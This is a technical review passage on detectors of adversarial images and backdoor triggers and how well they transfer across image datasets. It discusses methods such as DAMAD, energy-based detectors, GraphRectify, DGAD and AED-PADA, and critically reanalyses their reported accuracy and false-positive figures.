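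The same perturbation can have different effects on different images. Goswami and colleagues found that perturbations harmed face recognition more on PaSC, a collection of lower-quality snapshots, than on MEDS. When they shrank the MEDS photographs before adding the perturbations, the harm increased. Counting failed attacks could therefore distort a comparison of a detector's recall between face collections.

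### DAMAD and the detector before it

Agarwal, Goswami and colleagues (2022, first published online in 2021) designed *DAMAD*, a "database, attack, and model agnostic adversarial perturbation detector", to work regardless of the dataset, the attack or the protected network. The detector combines two descriptions of the image. The first is an embedding, a short list of numbers produced by an autoencoder, which is a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The second is a set of texture statistics computed from the features of a convolutional network.

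Autoencoder embeddings and texture statistics might complement each other. An embedding has to describe the main content of an image so that the autoencoder can reconstruct it, while texture statistics describe how fine detail is distributed. A classifier given both could in principle learn how much fine detail is normal for a given kind of content, and so avoid treating every detailed photograph as an attack. However, the embedding may describe a new collection poorly, because the autoencoder was trained on other images.

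*DAMAD* reports tests on ImageNet, CIFAR-10, MNIST and the face collections Multi-PIE, MEDS and PaSC, with nearly a quarter of a million clean and attacked images in all. The tests included training on one dataset and testing on another, as well as changes of attack and network. The abstract describes the detector as effective in comparison with recent algorithms but gives no scores to compare with the 82% false-positive rate of Wang's Multi-PIE detector. The datasets allow the same difficult test, training on Multi-PIE and testing on ImageNet. The false-positive rate in that test would be the most informative number for a detector described as independent of its training data.

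Goswami and colleagues also tested their 2019 detector across face databases. It detects abnormal responses in the hidden layers of a face-recognition network. They argue that a detector for live use has to work on databases and attacks absent from its training, and they list cross-database evaluation among the paper's contributions. The network can stay the same in such a test because a face-recognition system compares features of two photographs and doesn't need a fixed list of people. Face recognition is therefore one of the few fields in which an experimenter can change the images and keep both the protected network and the attack pattern.

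However, some of the distortions in that study, such as black grid lines, a band across the eyes and a beard-shaped mask, are plainly visible and so fall outside the usual definition of an adversarial example. High detection rates on those would be little evidence that a detector can find faint perturbations. Goswami and colleagues consider feature squeezing effective on detailed, high-resolution images but doubt that it would work on low-resolution cropped faces. If they are right, a detector with no trained weights could still fail on a face collection because a small crop has too little detail to spare.

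## Detectors adjusted with a small sample of the new collection

The owner of a new collection usually has some clean images, even if nobody has labelled them or made adversarial versions of them. When a transferred detector fails mainly by flagging clean images, as Wang's Multi-PIE detector did on ImageNet, a few hundred clean images from the new collection may be enough to fix it. An engineer can use them to reset the detector's threshold or continue its training.

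### Layer-wise energy separation

Moitra, Kim and Panda (2022) tested a detector with a reset threshold in *Adversarial Detection without Model Information*. The detector is a three-layer convolutional network that takes only the image as input. Its layers have 8, 16 and 32 output channels and about 5,900 weights in total, compared with about 500,000 in Metzen's detector by their count.

The detector's score is the average size of a layer's outputs, which they call the energy:

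$$E^{l}(x) = \frac{1}{chw}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\sum_{j=1}^{h}\sum_{k=1}^{w}\big|Z_l^{i,j,k}(x)\big| .$$

Here $Z_l$ stands for the outputs of layer $l$, which has $c$ channels of height $h$ and width $w$. A layer with only four outputs, 0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0, would have an energy of 0.1.

Training pulls the energy of clean images towards a low target $\lambda_n$ and that of adversarial images towards a higher target $\lambda_a$. With $y=1$ for a clean image and $y=0$ for an adversarial one, the loss is

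$$\mathcal{L} = y\,(E^{l}-\lambda_n)^2 + (1-y)\,(E^{l}-\lambda_a)^2 .$$

The clean target is 0.1 in every layer, while the adversarial target rises from 0.9 in the first layer to 1.3 in the second and 2.3 in the third. The layers train one at a time. Once a layer has learned to separate clean from adversarial images, its weights stay fixed and the next layer trains on its outputs. Each layer widens the gap between the two groups, which helps with weak attacks, such as PGD at 4/255, that early layers may fail to separate from clean images.

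The detector labels an image as clean or adversarial using the energy of the last layer. Moitra, Kim and Panda set the threshold at the 95th percentile of clean-image energies, so the detector should flag about 5% of clean images.

This design is easy to apply to a new image collection. The adversarial training images come from PGD attacks on a stand-in network, so the detector doesn't depend on the protected classifier's layers or its number of classes. A convolutional network can also accept images of different sizes, and the energy is an average, so it doesn't automatically grow with image size.

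In effect, the detector amplifies noise. Training sharply raised its Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. Designers of robust classifiers usually try to keep this constant low. The detector scored as well on images with Gaussian noise as on those attacked with FGSM. Moitra, Kim and Panda count such noise as an attack, but a grainy scan or a photograph taken at night may contain similar noise naturally. If every image in a collection is grainy, a higher threshold would remove the false alarms but might let more attacks through.

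The detector did no better than guessing against FAB, with a score of 0.5. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and such a small change hardly affects the energy. When the attacker had full access to the classifier, 99% of FAB images fooled it, and 92% still fooled it undetected once the detector was in place. The detector's scores for clean and attacked images overlap almost entirely, so a new threshold can't help. C&W, Square Attack and AutoAttack fell in between, with scores of about 0.79.

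### The reported AUC may be balanced accuracy

*Adversarial Detection without Model Information* presents these scores as AUCs, but they change with the threshold, and a true AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. The table shows the scores for PGD attacks on CIFAR-100 at three thresholds. The last column gives the average of 1 and the share of clean images that should pass at each threshold.

| Threshold (percentile of clean energies) | PGD at 4/255 | PGD at 8/255 | PGD at 16/255 | Average of 1 and the clean share |
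|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 95th | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.975 |
| 97th | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.985 |

The scores would behave this way if the researchers had calculated the area from the detector's yes-or-no decisions instead of its energies. The ROC curve then has a single point between its two corners, at false-positive rate $F$ and recall $R$. The area under the two straight lines through that point is

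$$\frac{FR}{2} + \frac{(1-F)(1+R)}{2} = \frac{R + (1-F)}{2} .$$

This score is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of clean images that the detector lets through. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, the detector flags 5% of clean images ($F = 0.05$), so the score cannot exceed 0.975 even with perfect recall. That rounds to 0.98, the highest score in the main results.

Other figures in the paper support this reading. Adding the detector reduced the share of clean images that the system accepted and classified correctly from 59% to 56%, as expected if the detector rejects 5% of clean images. Every C&W image made with full access to the classifier fooled it, and 39% still fooled it without being detected, so the detector flagged 61%. Together, these rates give a balanced accuracy of 0.78, and the reported score is 0.79. The result for the $\ell_2$ version of PGD with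 full access doesn't fit, because the error rates imply a balanced accuracy of at most 0.88 but the reported score is 0.98.

The explanation is inferred from published numbers, and the one mismatch leaves some doubt. If it is right, a score of 0.79 means a recall of about 63% at a 5% false-positive rate. The true AUC would probably be higher than the reported one, because an ROC curve with the usual bowed shape lies on or above the two straight lines. Balanced accuracy is arguably more useful than AUC for deciding whether to use the detector after resetting its threshold.

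### Results with 200 clean target images

Moitra, Kim and Panda move the detector to a new dataset without changing its weights. They run 200 clean images from the new dataset through it and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the resulting energies. They present this as the first demonstration that a detector can transfer between datasets, although Goswami's group had already tested one across face databases in 2019.

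Moitra, Kim and Panda trained a detector on Tiny ImageNet and tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The training attacks used a ResNet-18 network and the test attacks a MobileNet-v2, so the attacked network changed along with the images. They plot the scores in a chart and describe those on CIFAR-100 as similar to the scores of detectors trained on CIFAR-100. The detectors trained on CIFAR-100 scored 0.98 against FGSM and 0.96 to 0.97 against PGD at 4/255, but they missed many of the harder C&W and AutoAttack examples, scoring 0.75 to 0.79.

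A detector trained on only 40% of Tiny ImageNet, about 40,000 clean images, also transferred successfully, according to the paper. Many specialised collections contain far fewer images, but the training images can come from a public dataset, so the owner of a small collection needs to supply only the 200 images used to set the threshold.

The researchers reported conflicting results for transfer in the opposite direction. In 2022 they wrote that a detector trained on CIFAR-100 transferred reasonably well to Tiny ImageNet. In *RobustEdge*, Moitra, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023) tested a revised version of the detector and found that it transferred well from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 but not to Tiny ImageNet. When trained on Tiny ImageNet, the revised detector again worked on both CIFAR datasets, with AUCs above 0.9 against gradient-based attacks such as PGD and above 0.7 against attacks such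 as AutoAttack. They did not list FAB among the attacks.

The revised detector is for cameras and other low-power devices that send images to a classifier on a remote server. It stores its weights at lower precision and stops early when it can. The first layer accepts an image if its energy is below the 62nd percentile of clean energies and flags it if its energy is above the 97th. Images in between go to the second layer, which works the same way, and the third layer makes a final decision at the 92nd percentile. Moving the detector to a new collection therefore requires resetting five thresholds, again with 200 clean images from that collection.

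Early stopping might explain why the two papers disagree, because it lets the detector accept a weakly attacked image at the first layer, where clean and attacked scores are least separated. The training attacks also came from different networks. Moitra and colleagues reset the thresholds for Tiny ImageNet, so a simple shift in the clean scores can't explain the failure. The clean and attacked scores must have overlapped more than on CIFAR-100.

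The success on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence of broad transfer. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of the same collection of tiny web pictures, with the same image size and similar processing. Tiny ImageNet pictures have four times as many pixels. Maiya found that the important frequencies of a perturbation differ between CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. This might explain the failure, but then transfer in the opposite direction should also have been difficult, and it worked. Varied training data may matter more, as Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and twice as many training images as CIFAR-100. All three are general collections, and neither paper tests the method on faces, scans or road signs.

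### How precise a threshold from 200 images can be

Setting a threshold at the 95th percentile of 200 clean scores doesn't guarantee a false-positive rate of 5%. On average, 10 of the 200 images would lie above the true 95th percentile of the whole collection, but chance makes this number vary with a standard deviation of about 3. As a share of the sample, that is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{200}} \approx 0.015 ,$$

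where $p$ is the intended false-positive rate and $n$ the number of images. The true rate is therefore 5%, give or take about 1.5 percentage points. In 95% of samples it would lie between about 2.4% and 8.4%. A system that receives 10,000 clean images a day would raise about 500 false alarms, but anything from 240 to 840 would be unsurprising. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many images.

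The calculation applies to any detector with continuous scores, whatever their distribution, as long as the 200 images are a random sample of what the system will receive. If a hospital takes all 200 from one scanner, the error could be much larger on images from another.

Two hundred images are too few to set a threshold with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the rate at which true and false alarms were equally common in the earlier example. The strictest threshold they support is their highest score, which a new clean image would exceed with a probability of 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. An average false-positive rate of 0.1% requires about 1,000 images.

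However many clean images the engineer has, measuring recall at the new threshold still requires attacked ones.

### Fine-tuning on 100 road signs

Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, trained their detector further on target images and published figures from before and after. Their detector looks for backdoor triggers, not adversarial examples. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a classifier's training data or weights so that it gives a chosen answer whenever an image contains a particular pattern, the trigger. An adversarial example works without such tampering, and many triggers, such as a white square, are easy to see. The recall figures therefore don't carry over to adversarial examples. The false alarms are more relevant, because they arise when a frequency-based detector is given unfamiliar clean images.

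The detector first applies the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of cosine waves. A six-layer convolutional network then labels the image as clean or manipulated. Zeng's group trained it on clean images and on copies altered with random rectangles, Gaussian noise, shadows or a faint overlay of another picture. The training set contained none of the triggers used in the tests.

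The group fine-tuned with only 100 clean target images, making an altered copy of each and continuing training on the resulting 200 images. The same approach might suit an adversarial-example detector if simple alterations could stand in for real attacks, because nobody would have to attack the classifier to produce training images.

The researchers used two collections of road signs, the German benchmark GTSRB and the Chinese TSRD, which has about 4,170 images. Half the images in each test set were clean and half were manipulated. The table averages their results, in percentages, over seven triggers on GTSRB and five on TSRD. Because the test sets are balanced, the false-positive rate can be calculated from accuracy $A$ and recall $R$ as $F = 1 + R - 2A$.

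| Trained on | Tested on | Fine-tuned? | Mean accuracy | Mean recall | Calculated false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | GTSRB | no | 93.0 | 98.1 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | no | 68.0 | 99.2 | 63 |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | yes | 87.7 | 91.2 | 17 for most triggers |
| CIFAR-10 | TSRD | no | 60.0 | 95.7 | 76 |
| CIFAR-10 | TSRD | yes | 84.1 | 92.9 | 25 |
| GTSRB | TSRD | no | 61.3 | 93.4 | 71 |
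| GTSRB | TSRD | yes | 82.0 | 97.1 | 33 |

Without fine-tuning, the detectors caught nearly all the triggers but flagged most of the clean road signs. On GTSRB, fine-tuning cut the transfer gap in accuracy from 25 points to about 5. The group considered TSRD too small to train a detector on, so there is no such figure for that collection. Even after fine-tuning, the detectors flagged between a quarter and a third of TSRD's clean images, too many for most practical uses.

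On TSRD, fine-tuning cut the GTSRB detector's false-positive rate from 71% to 33%, while recall stayed the same or rose for every trigger. Raising the threshold can reduce false positives but can't increase recall, so fine-tuning must have made the detector better at separating clean from manipulated images. The group didn't test a new threshold by itself, so it is unclear how much of the improvement that would have achieved.

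Results for the Blend trigger, which lays a second picture faintly over the first, show the risk of fine-tuning on so few images. The CIFAR-10 detector caught 96% of Blend images on GTSRB before fine-tuning but only 46% afterwards. The false-positive rate improved from 63% to 17%, so checking that rate alone would not have revealed the drop. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop to the large difference between CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. They suggest that TSRD is a closer match to CIFAR-10, since fine-tuning the same detector there raised recall on Blend from 86% to 92%. But the unadjusted detector raised more false alarms on TSRD than on GTSRB, which suggests that TSRD was not the closer match. The drop could also be due to which 100 images happened to be chosen.

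A detector trained on German road signs (GTSRB) did not work well on Chinese ones (TSRD). It flagged 71% of them, almost as many as the detector trained on animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). After fine-tuning, the CIFAR-10 detector was the more accurate of the two for four of the five triggers, which Zeng's group attributes to its larger training set. Training on both datasets together raised accuracy on TSRD to 66% before fine-tuning, but accuracy after fine-tuning was 83.8%, no better than with CIFAR-10 alone. A shared subject seems to have helped little, which fits the evidence from steganalysis that image processing can matter more than what a picture shows.

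Zeng and colleagues also designed a smooth trigger with little high-frequency detail. The detector trained on GTSRB caught only 55% of GTSRB images that carried it. Further training on examples of this trigger raised the detection rate to 86%, but an engineer defending a new collection may not have such examples.

### Adapting a new classifier to an old detector

A detector that uses the classifier's activations needs more than a new threshold if the new collection also needs a new classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far designed *GraphRectify* to translate a new classifier's activations into a form that an existing detector can use, but they tested it without changing the dataset.

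The original detector takes activations from four stages of the classifier and averages each stage over the image. A small trained layer then turns each average into a list of 128 numbers, called a node. The detector links the four nodes into a graph, with stronger links between more similar nodes, and recalculates the links for every image. The nodes exchange information along these links in two rounds, and a small network then calculates the probability that the image is adversarial.

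When the classifier changes, the graph part of the detector and the final network stay fixed. New layers turn the new classifier's activations into nodes, and a small network called a rectifier corrects each node:

$$\tilde v_i^{\,t} = v_i^{\,t} + \eta \tanh\!\big(R_i([v_i^{\,t}, v_i^{\,s}])\big) .$$

Here $v_i^{\,t}$ is the node from stage $i$ of the new classifier, $v_i^{\,s}$ is the matching node from the old classifier for the same image, and $R_i$ is the rectifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set $\eta$ to 0.1, so no number in a node can change by more than 0.1. The correction needs the old classifier's activations, so the system must run both classifiers on every image it screens.

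Adapting the detector requires labelled images and PGD attacks on the new classifier, so clean images alone are not enough. The test attacks were designed to fool both the classifier and the detector. The table gives mean AUCs over three changes of classifier and four attacks. It lists the adapted detector first, then a detector of the same basic design trained from scratch on the same images. SVHN contains digits from photographs of house numbers.

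| Share of training images used | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.826 / 0.867 | 0.564 / 0.727 | 0.903 / 0.771 |
| 5% | 0.933 / 0.910 | 0.758 / 0.802 | 0.944 / 0.838 |
| 10% | 0.943 / 0.916 | 0.819 / 0.821 | 0.947 / 0.830 |
| 25% | 0.942 / 0.905 | 0.869 / 0.824 | 0.943 / 0.834 |
| 100% | 0.932 / 0.888 | 0.870 / 0.840 | 0.954 / 0.821 |

Across all conditions, the adapted detector had an AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for the one trained from scratch. Without the rectifiers, the adapted detector's AUC fell to 0.819, so reusing the graph alone did not beat training from scratch. The largest gain came when the new classifier had a substantially different design. When the classifier changed from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2, the AUC was 0.850 with adaptation and 0.781 without reusing the old detector.

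STL-10 is the closest in size to a small specialised collection, with 13,000 labelled photographs, of which about 9,100 were available for training. With about 90 or 450 images, training a new detector from scratch worked better than adapting an existing one. With 900 the results were practically the same, and with about 2,300 adaptation worked better. This suggests that someone with a few hundred images would get better results by training a new detector.

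However, the short training limits this comparison, and more training might have helped the adapted detector on the smallest samples. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, both detectors trained for only five passes over the data, in batches of 128 images. The 1% sample of STL-10 has 90 images, which fit into a single batch, so each detector's weights changed only about five times. On SVHN, where the adapted detector did better even with 1% of the data, training lasted 30 passes.

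The training schedule may also have limited the detector trained from scratch when data were plentiful. Each pass included at most 20 batches, so on CIFAR-10 this detector trained on at most 12,800 of the roughly 42,000 clean images available. Its AUC was lower with all the data than with 10% of it. The adapted detector also benefited from the source detector's earlier training. A longer schedule for both might narrow or reverse the gap.

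Moving the detector to a new classifier without any adaptation gave an AUC of 0.299, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Vashagh and Razavi-Far conclude that the old detector's ranking did not carry over to the new classifier. The attacks probably contributed to the low AUC, because they were designed to lower the detector's score, and a successful one can give an attacked image a lower score than a clean one. The unadapted detector was useless against these attacks, but the result doesn't show how it would have done against ordinary PGD.

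The method would be harder to apply to a new collection. To screen retinal photographs with a detector built around a CIFAR-10 classifier, the system would have to run every photograph through that classifier to obtain the reference nodes. The classifier has learned to recognise objects such as cats and trucks, so its activations on a retinal photograph may be a poor guide for correcting the new activations.

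### Learning from a handful of examples

Few-shot learning prepares a model to adapt from very few labelled examples, often by training it on many small tasks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far cite two detectors of this kind, *MetaAdvDet* and a 2024 method by Liu and colleagues, both aimed mainly at previously unseen attacks. To prepare a detector for a specialised collection, the training tasks would have to vary the dataset as well as the attack.

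A direct test on chest X-rays, for example, would adapt a detector trained on a general collection using 20, 50, 100 or 200 X-rays and their attacked versions. Researchers could compare fine-tuning the detector, resetting its threshold, and training a new detector from scratch on the same X-rays. They should repeat each comparison with several random samples, because the Blend result suggests that one set of 100 images can be misleading. They would also need separate X-rays for setting the final threshold and for testing, since a detector may give unusually low scores to clean images it was trained on. An experiment that fine-tunes on 100 clean images would therefore need about 1,300 in total, including 200 for setting the threshold and 1,000 for estimating the false-positive rate with reasonable precision.

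## Detectors trained on several datasets or attacks to cope with unseen ones

Some collection owners can't supply even a few hundred images in advance, for example because their cameras are not yet running. They need a detector that works on a collection it wasn't trained on, which is the aim of domain generalisation. Researchers have tried to build one by training on several image datasets, on several attacks, or on synthetic noise that imitates many attacks. Of these three approaches, only the first varies the clean images, and unfamiliar clean images caused nearly all the errors of Chao Wang's Multi-PIE detector on ImageNet.

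### How DGAD trains on several datasets

Li, Angelov and Suri (2023) describe a detector called DGAD in *Domain Generalization and Feature Fusion for Cross-domain Imperceptible Adversarial Attack Detection*. A feature extractor turns the image into features, and a detector head uses them to label the image clean or adversarial. If both parts train together on one dataset, each can adapt to the quirks of the other, and the pair may fail on new images. DGAD therefore trains each part with several versions of the other, one for each training domain.

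The extractor learns by minimising

$$\min_{\phi,\,\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n}\ \mathbb{E}_{D_i}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{at}\big(y,\ \theta_i(\phi(x))\big)\Big].$$

In words, training takes an image $x$ with label $y$ from domain $D_i$, passes it through the shared extractor and then through head $\theta_i$, and penalises a wrong answer. The extractor has to produce features that all $n$ heads can use. The loss for the shared head swaps the roles:

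$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n}\ \mathbb{E}_{D_i}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\Big[\ell\big(y,\ \theta(\phi_i(x))\big)\Big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, which is small when the head gives the right label a high probability. The two stages don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel. The finished system joins the shared extractor to the shared head.

Each pair also has a local loss $\mathcal{L}_{at}$, the sum of the cross-entropy over copies of the image attacked at different random strengths. Each copy enters a different layer of the extractor, and a fusion network combines the resulting features so that the head learns from weak and strong perturbations together.

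The formulas don't quite match the stated aim. Li and colleagues want features that work even with a head that has never processed the image's domain, which would mean sending images from one domain through another domain's head. As printed, the formula sends each domain's images only to that domain's head.

### DGAD's results on ImageNet-R

In the main experiment, DGAD was trained on 50,000 images each from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, then tested on 10,000 images from ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons, embroidery, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and SSAH, which hides its changes in high-frequency detail. Their strength varied at random between 0.01 and 0.04, or about 2.6/255 to 10/255 if those figures are maximum-norm limits.

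A harder test changed both the attack and the dataset. DGAD was trained on only two domains, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each with its own attack, and tested on ImageNet-R with a third attack. The table gives the detection rate in percent for two sizes of DGAD and three of the seven methods it was compared with.

| Detector | New dataset: FGSM | PGD | SSAH | New dataset and attack: FGSM | PGD | SSAH |
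|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGAD, five layers | 75.0 | 76.3 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 69.5 |
| DGAD, three layers | 67.3 | 69.4 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 68.1 | 64.0 |
| Sim-DNN | 64.5 | 66.9 | 59.2 | 60.8 | 63.3 | 55.2 |
| Epi-FCR | 57.3 | 60.0 | 49.4 | 56.9 | 59.4 | 49.1 |
| MetaQDA | 55.1 | 59.2 | 48.8 | 50.4 | 55.5 | 43.7 |

The seven competing methods scored between 48% and 67% in the main test. Sim-DNN, which compares an image with stored typical examples, scored highest. Epi-FCR and MetaQDA are general methods for domain generalisation, and L-RED detects backdoors, so outperforming these three is weaker evidence than outperforming other adversarial-example detectors.

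The five-layer DGAD scored only 1.2 to 3.1 points lower when the attack also changed, even though its training data no longer included ImageNet. It therefore had much less variety to learn from, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are closely related. The small drop suggests that the ImageNet photographs added little, which is odd for a method meant to benefit from varied datasets. Li and colleagues also say that DGAD tends to lose less than its rivals in the harder test, but one rival, Epi-FCR, lost at most 0.6 points from already low scores.

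Neither test included a detector trained on ImageNet-R, so the transfer gap is unknown.

### Doubts about the numbers

Li and colleagues write that DGAD was 25.9% more accurate than Sim-DNN against PGD. Their table shows 76.3% for DGAD and 66.9% for Sim-DNN, a difference of 9.4 points. That is a 14% gain relative to Sim-DNN's score, or a 28% reduction in errors, so none of the usual calculations gives 25.9%.

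A more serious problem is that two of the reported detection rates are below the 50% that guessing would give on a balanced test. The paper defines the detection rate as accuracy over clean and attacked images. In the ablation study, which removes parts of the design to see what each contributes, DGAD scored 33.5% with the domain-specific losses, the local losses and the fusion network all removed. Reversing the answers of a detector with that score would give 66.5% accuracy. MetaQDA scored 43.7%.

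One possible explanation is that the test contained only attacked images, in which case the detection rate is recall and can take any value. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Adversarial Attack Detection* (Li, Angelov and Suri, 2024), a later paper by the same researchers, gives this some support because it reports results for clean and attacked images separately. Sim-DNN correctly classified 79.2% of clean ImageNet-R images and 60.3% of attacked ones, an average of 69.8%. Its mean score in the DGAD paper was 63.5%, closer to the figure for attacked images than to the average. This is only weak evidence, because the two papers used different training data and mostly different attacks.

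If the scores are recall, DGAD caught about three-quarters of the attacks, but its false-positive rate is unknown. If they are accuracy on a balanced test, it misclassified about a quarter of the images. Neither result would be good enough for a system that screens thousands of mostly clean images a day.

In the same study, the researchers call the local losses the most influential part of the detector because adding them alone to the bare design gave the biggest gain. But removing them from the complete detector lowered the score by only 3.7 points, while removing the fusion network lowered it by 11.1 and removing the domain-specific losses by 12.8. By that measure, the partners from several domains matter most, if the scores can be trusted.

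The 2024 paper's results don't support the idea that a detector needs several datasets to cope with ImageNet-R. Its detector trained on 50,000 images from ImageNet alone, and learned features by making two altered versions of the same picture produce similar outputs and by grouping similar pictures. On ImageNet-R, the largest version of the detector wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean images and caught 86.8% of attacked ones, which is better than DGAD did with three datasets. The two papers used different sets of attacks, and Li and colleagues didn't include DGAD in the 2024 comparison, so it's impossible to say how much of the improvement comes from the new design.

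### Whether ImageNet-R is a specialised collection

ImageNet-R differs from ImageNet in texture. Its cartoons have flat areas of colour, and its embroidery has a regular fine grain that a detector might mistake for noise. The two collections share their classes, so an experimenter can use the same ImageNet classifier for both and change only the images.

It isn't specialised, however, because it shows many kinds of object in many media. Good results on it would show that a detector tolerates a change of style, but a retinal photograph also differs from ImageNet in subject, layout, camera and processing. In the main test, DGAD's training datasets also included ImageNet.

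A March 2023 project poster by Li and colleagues lists testing on real-world pictures, such as photos of infrastructure, as future work. In their 2024 paper, they instead used ImageNet-R, CIFAR-10 and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

### Treating each attack as a domain

A detector trained on one attack can do very well on similar attacks but much worse on a different kind. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a detector trained on FGSM averaged 99.8% accuracy on other gradient-based attacks. On TIPIM, an attack on face recognition, its macro-F1, a score that combines precision and recall for both classes, was 84.4%.

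Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AED-PADA*, therefore treat each attack as a domain and train their detector on a few attacks that together cover as many kinds of perturbation as possible. They start from ten older attacks, including FGSM, PGD, C&W and DeepFool, and train a network to tell them apart. This training makes the features of images made by the same attack more similar and those of images made by different attacks less similar. A clustering algorithm then groups the attacks with similar features.

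For a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10, this gave three groups of five, three and two attacks. The method picks one attack from each, so there were $5\times3\times2=30$ possible combinations. It chooses the one with the highest coverage score,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \text{spread}(H_i)}{\text{distance}\big(H_1\cup\dots\cup H_K,\ H_{\text{all}}\big)} .$$

$H_i$ is the set of features from chosen attack $i$, and $H_{\text{all}}$ is the set from all ten attacks. The score is high when each chosen attack produces varied features and the features from the chosen attacks together resemble the full set. The highest-scoring combination was C&W, BIM and DIM, a variant of BIM that randomly transforms the image at each step.

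Peng and colleagues tested the resulting detector on seven newer attacks it had not been trained on. At a perturbation limit of only 2/255, its average accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 90.4 to 93.5% for detectors trained on three attacks from a single group. Choosing the training attacks well therefore raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points on a familiar dataset.

### What AED-PADA needs from the target

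The second stage of AED-PADA borrows a technique called multi-source unsupervised domain adaptation. This normally uses labelled images from several source domains and unlabelled images from the target. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda L_d + \gamma L_{\text{disc}} .$$

$L_{\text{cls}}$ penalises wrong labels on the source images. $L_d$ penalises differences between each source's feature distribution and the target's. Each source has its own classifier, and $L_{\text{disc}}$ penalises disagreement between these classifiers on the target images. Peng and colleagues set both $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ to 1. The features come from the image and from a copy passed through three high-pass filters taken from steganalysis.

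AED-PADA uses no target images, labelled or unlabelled, although its technique is called domain adaptation. It substitutes 5,000 clean and 5,000 adversarial images from the training dataset, with 500 of the adversarial images from each of the ten attacks. Moving the detector to a new collection is therefore domain generalisation.

An engineer with unlabelled images from the new collection could in principle use them as the proxy. But half of the proxy images are adversarial, whereas almost all images in a real stream are clean. Making the source features match such a stream could push the features of attacked source images towards those of clean target images, when a detector needs to separate the two. The engineer would probably have to attack about half of the target images first.

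### Changing the network or the dataset

The cross-network tests used CIFAR-10 and switched between ResNet-18 and VGG-16 classifiers. The cross-dataset tests kept the ResNet-18 design and switched between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number digits. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with transfer gaps in brackets. The gaps are based on the accuracies the paper gives elsewhere for detectors trained on the target network or dataset.

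| Detector | ResNet-18 to VGG-16 | VGG-16 to ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 to SVHN | SVHN to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AED-PADA | 89.3 (−1.0) | 91.6 (3.1) | 83.0 (11.4) | 85.1 (9.6) |
| Steganalysis | 82.9 (0.7) | 85.2 (0.0) | 53.2 (27.8) | 78.2 (7.0) |
| Sentiment analysis | 80.8 (0.6) | 87.8 (0.2) | 58.9 (15.9) | 51.7 (36.2) |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | 74.2 (0.3) | 76.5 (−0.4) | 68.9 (1.6) | 73.4 (2.6) |
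| LID | – | – | 71.6 (−2.2) | 80.2 (4.1) |
| Mahalanobis | – | – | 62.4 (0.7) | 61.4 (8.2) |

The sentiment-analysis detector converts the classifier's activations into word-like vectors and analyses them as if they were text. LID and the Mahalanobis detector have no cross-network results because each depends on one network's layers.

AED-PADA lost at most 3 points when the network changed and about 10 when the dataset changed. The steganalysis and sentiment-analysis detectors show the same pattern even more clearly. A newer detector, from *Provable Adversarial Detection*, also lost fairly little accuracy when the network changed. It was trained on FGSM and PGD attacks against a ResNet-18, and was 1.5 to 6.5 points less accurate on three other attacks when they were generated against a different network.

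A detector can lose little accuracy on a new dataset and still be a poor choice. LID did slightly better on SVHN when trained on CIFAR-10 than when trained on SVHN itself, but its accuracy was only 72%. AED-PADA lost much more accuracy when the training and test datasets differed, but it was still the most accurate detector both from CIFAR-10 to SVHN and from SVHN to CIFAR-10.

The results don't support the prediction that moving from a varied collection to a narrow one is easier than the reverse. CIFAR-10 is more varied than SVHN, which contains only digits, yet the steganalysis detector lost 28 points going from CIFAR-10 to SVHN and only 7 going the other way. The sentiment-analysis detector lost more going from SVHN to CIFAR-10, and AED-PADA lost similar amounts in both directions.

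SVHN has a single subject, so it is closer to a specialised collection than ImageNet-R is. But its images are the same size as CIFAR-10's, so the test does not include the change in resolution that scans or retinal photographs would bring. Peng and colleagues also trained AED-PADA on ImageNet, where its accuracy was over 99%, but they left ImageNet out of the cross-dataset test.

### How many false alarms AED-PADA might raise

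Peng and colleagues report only accuracy, but some of their results also allow an estimate of the false-positive rate. When AED-PADA was trained and tested on SVHN with ResNet-18, its accuracy was the same, 99.73%, against five of the seven attacks. It probably caught every attacked image in those five tests and made all its errors on the clean images, which were the same each time. Its false-positive rate would then be 0.54%, and it can't be higher even if this explanation is wrong.

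That detector was only 74.5% accurate against APGD, a self-tuning version of PGD used in AutoAttack. Because it raised so few false alarms, this accuracy means it missed about half of the APGD images, even on its own training dataset.

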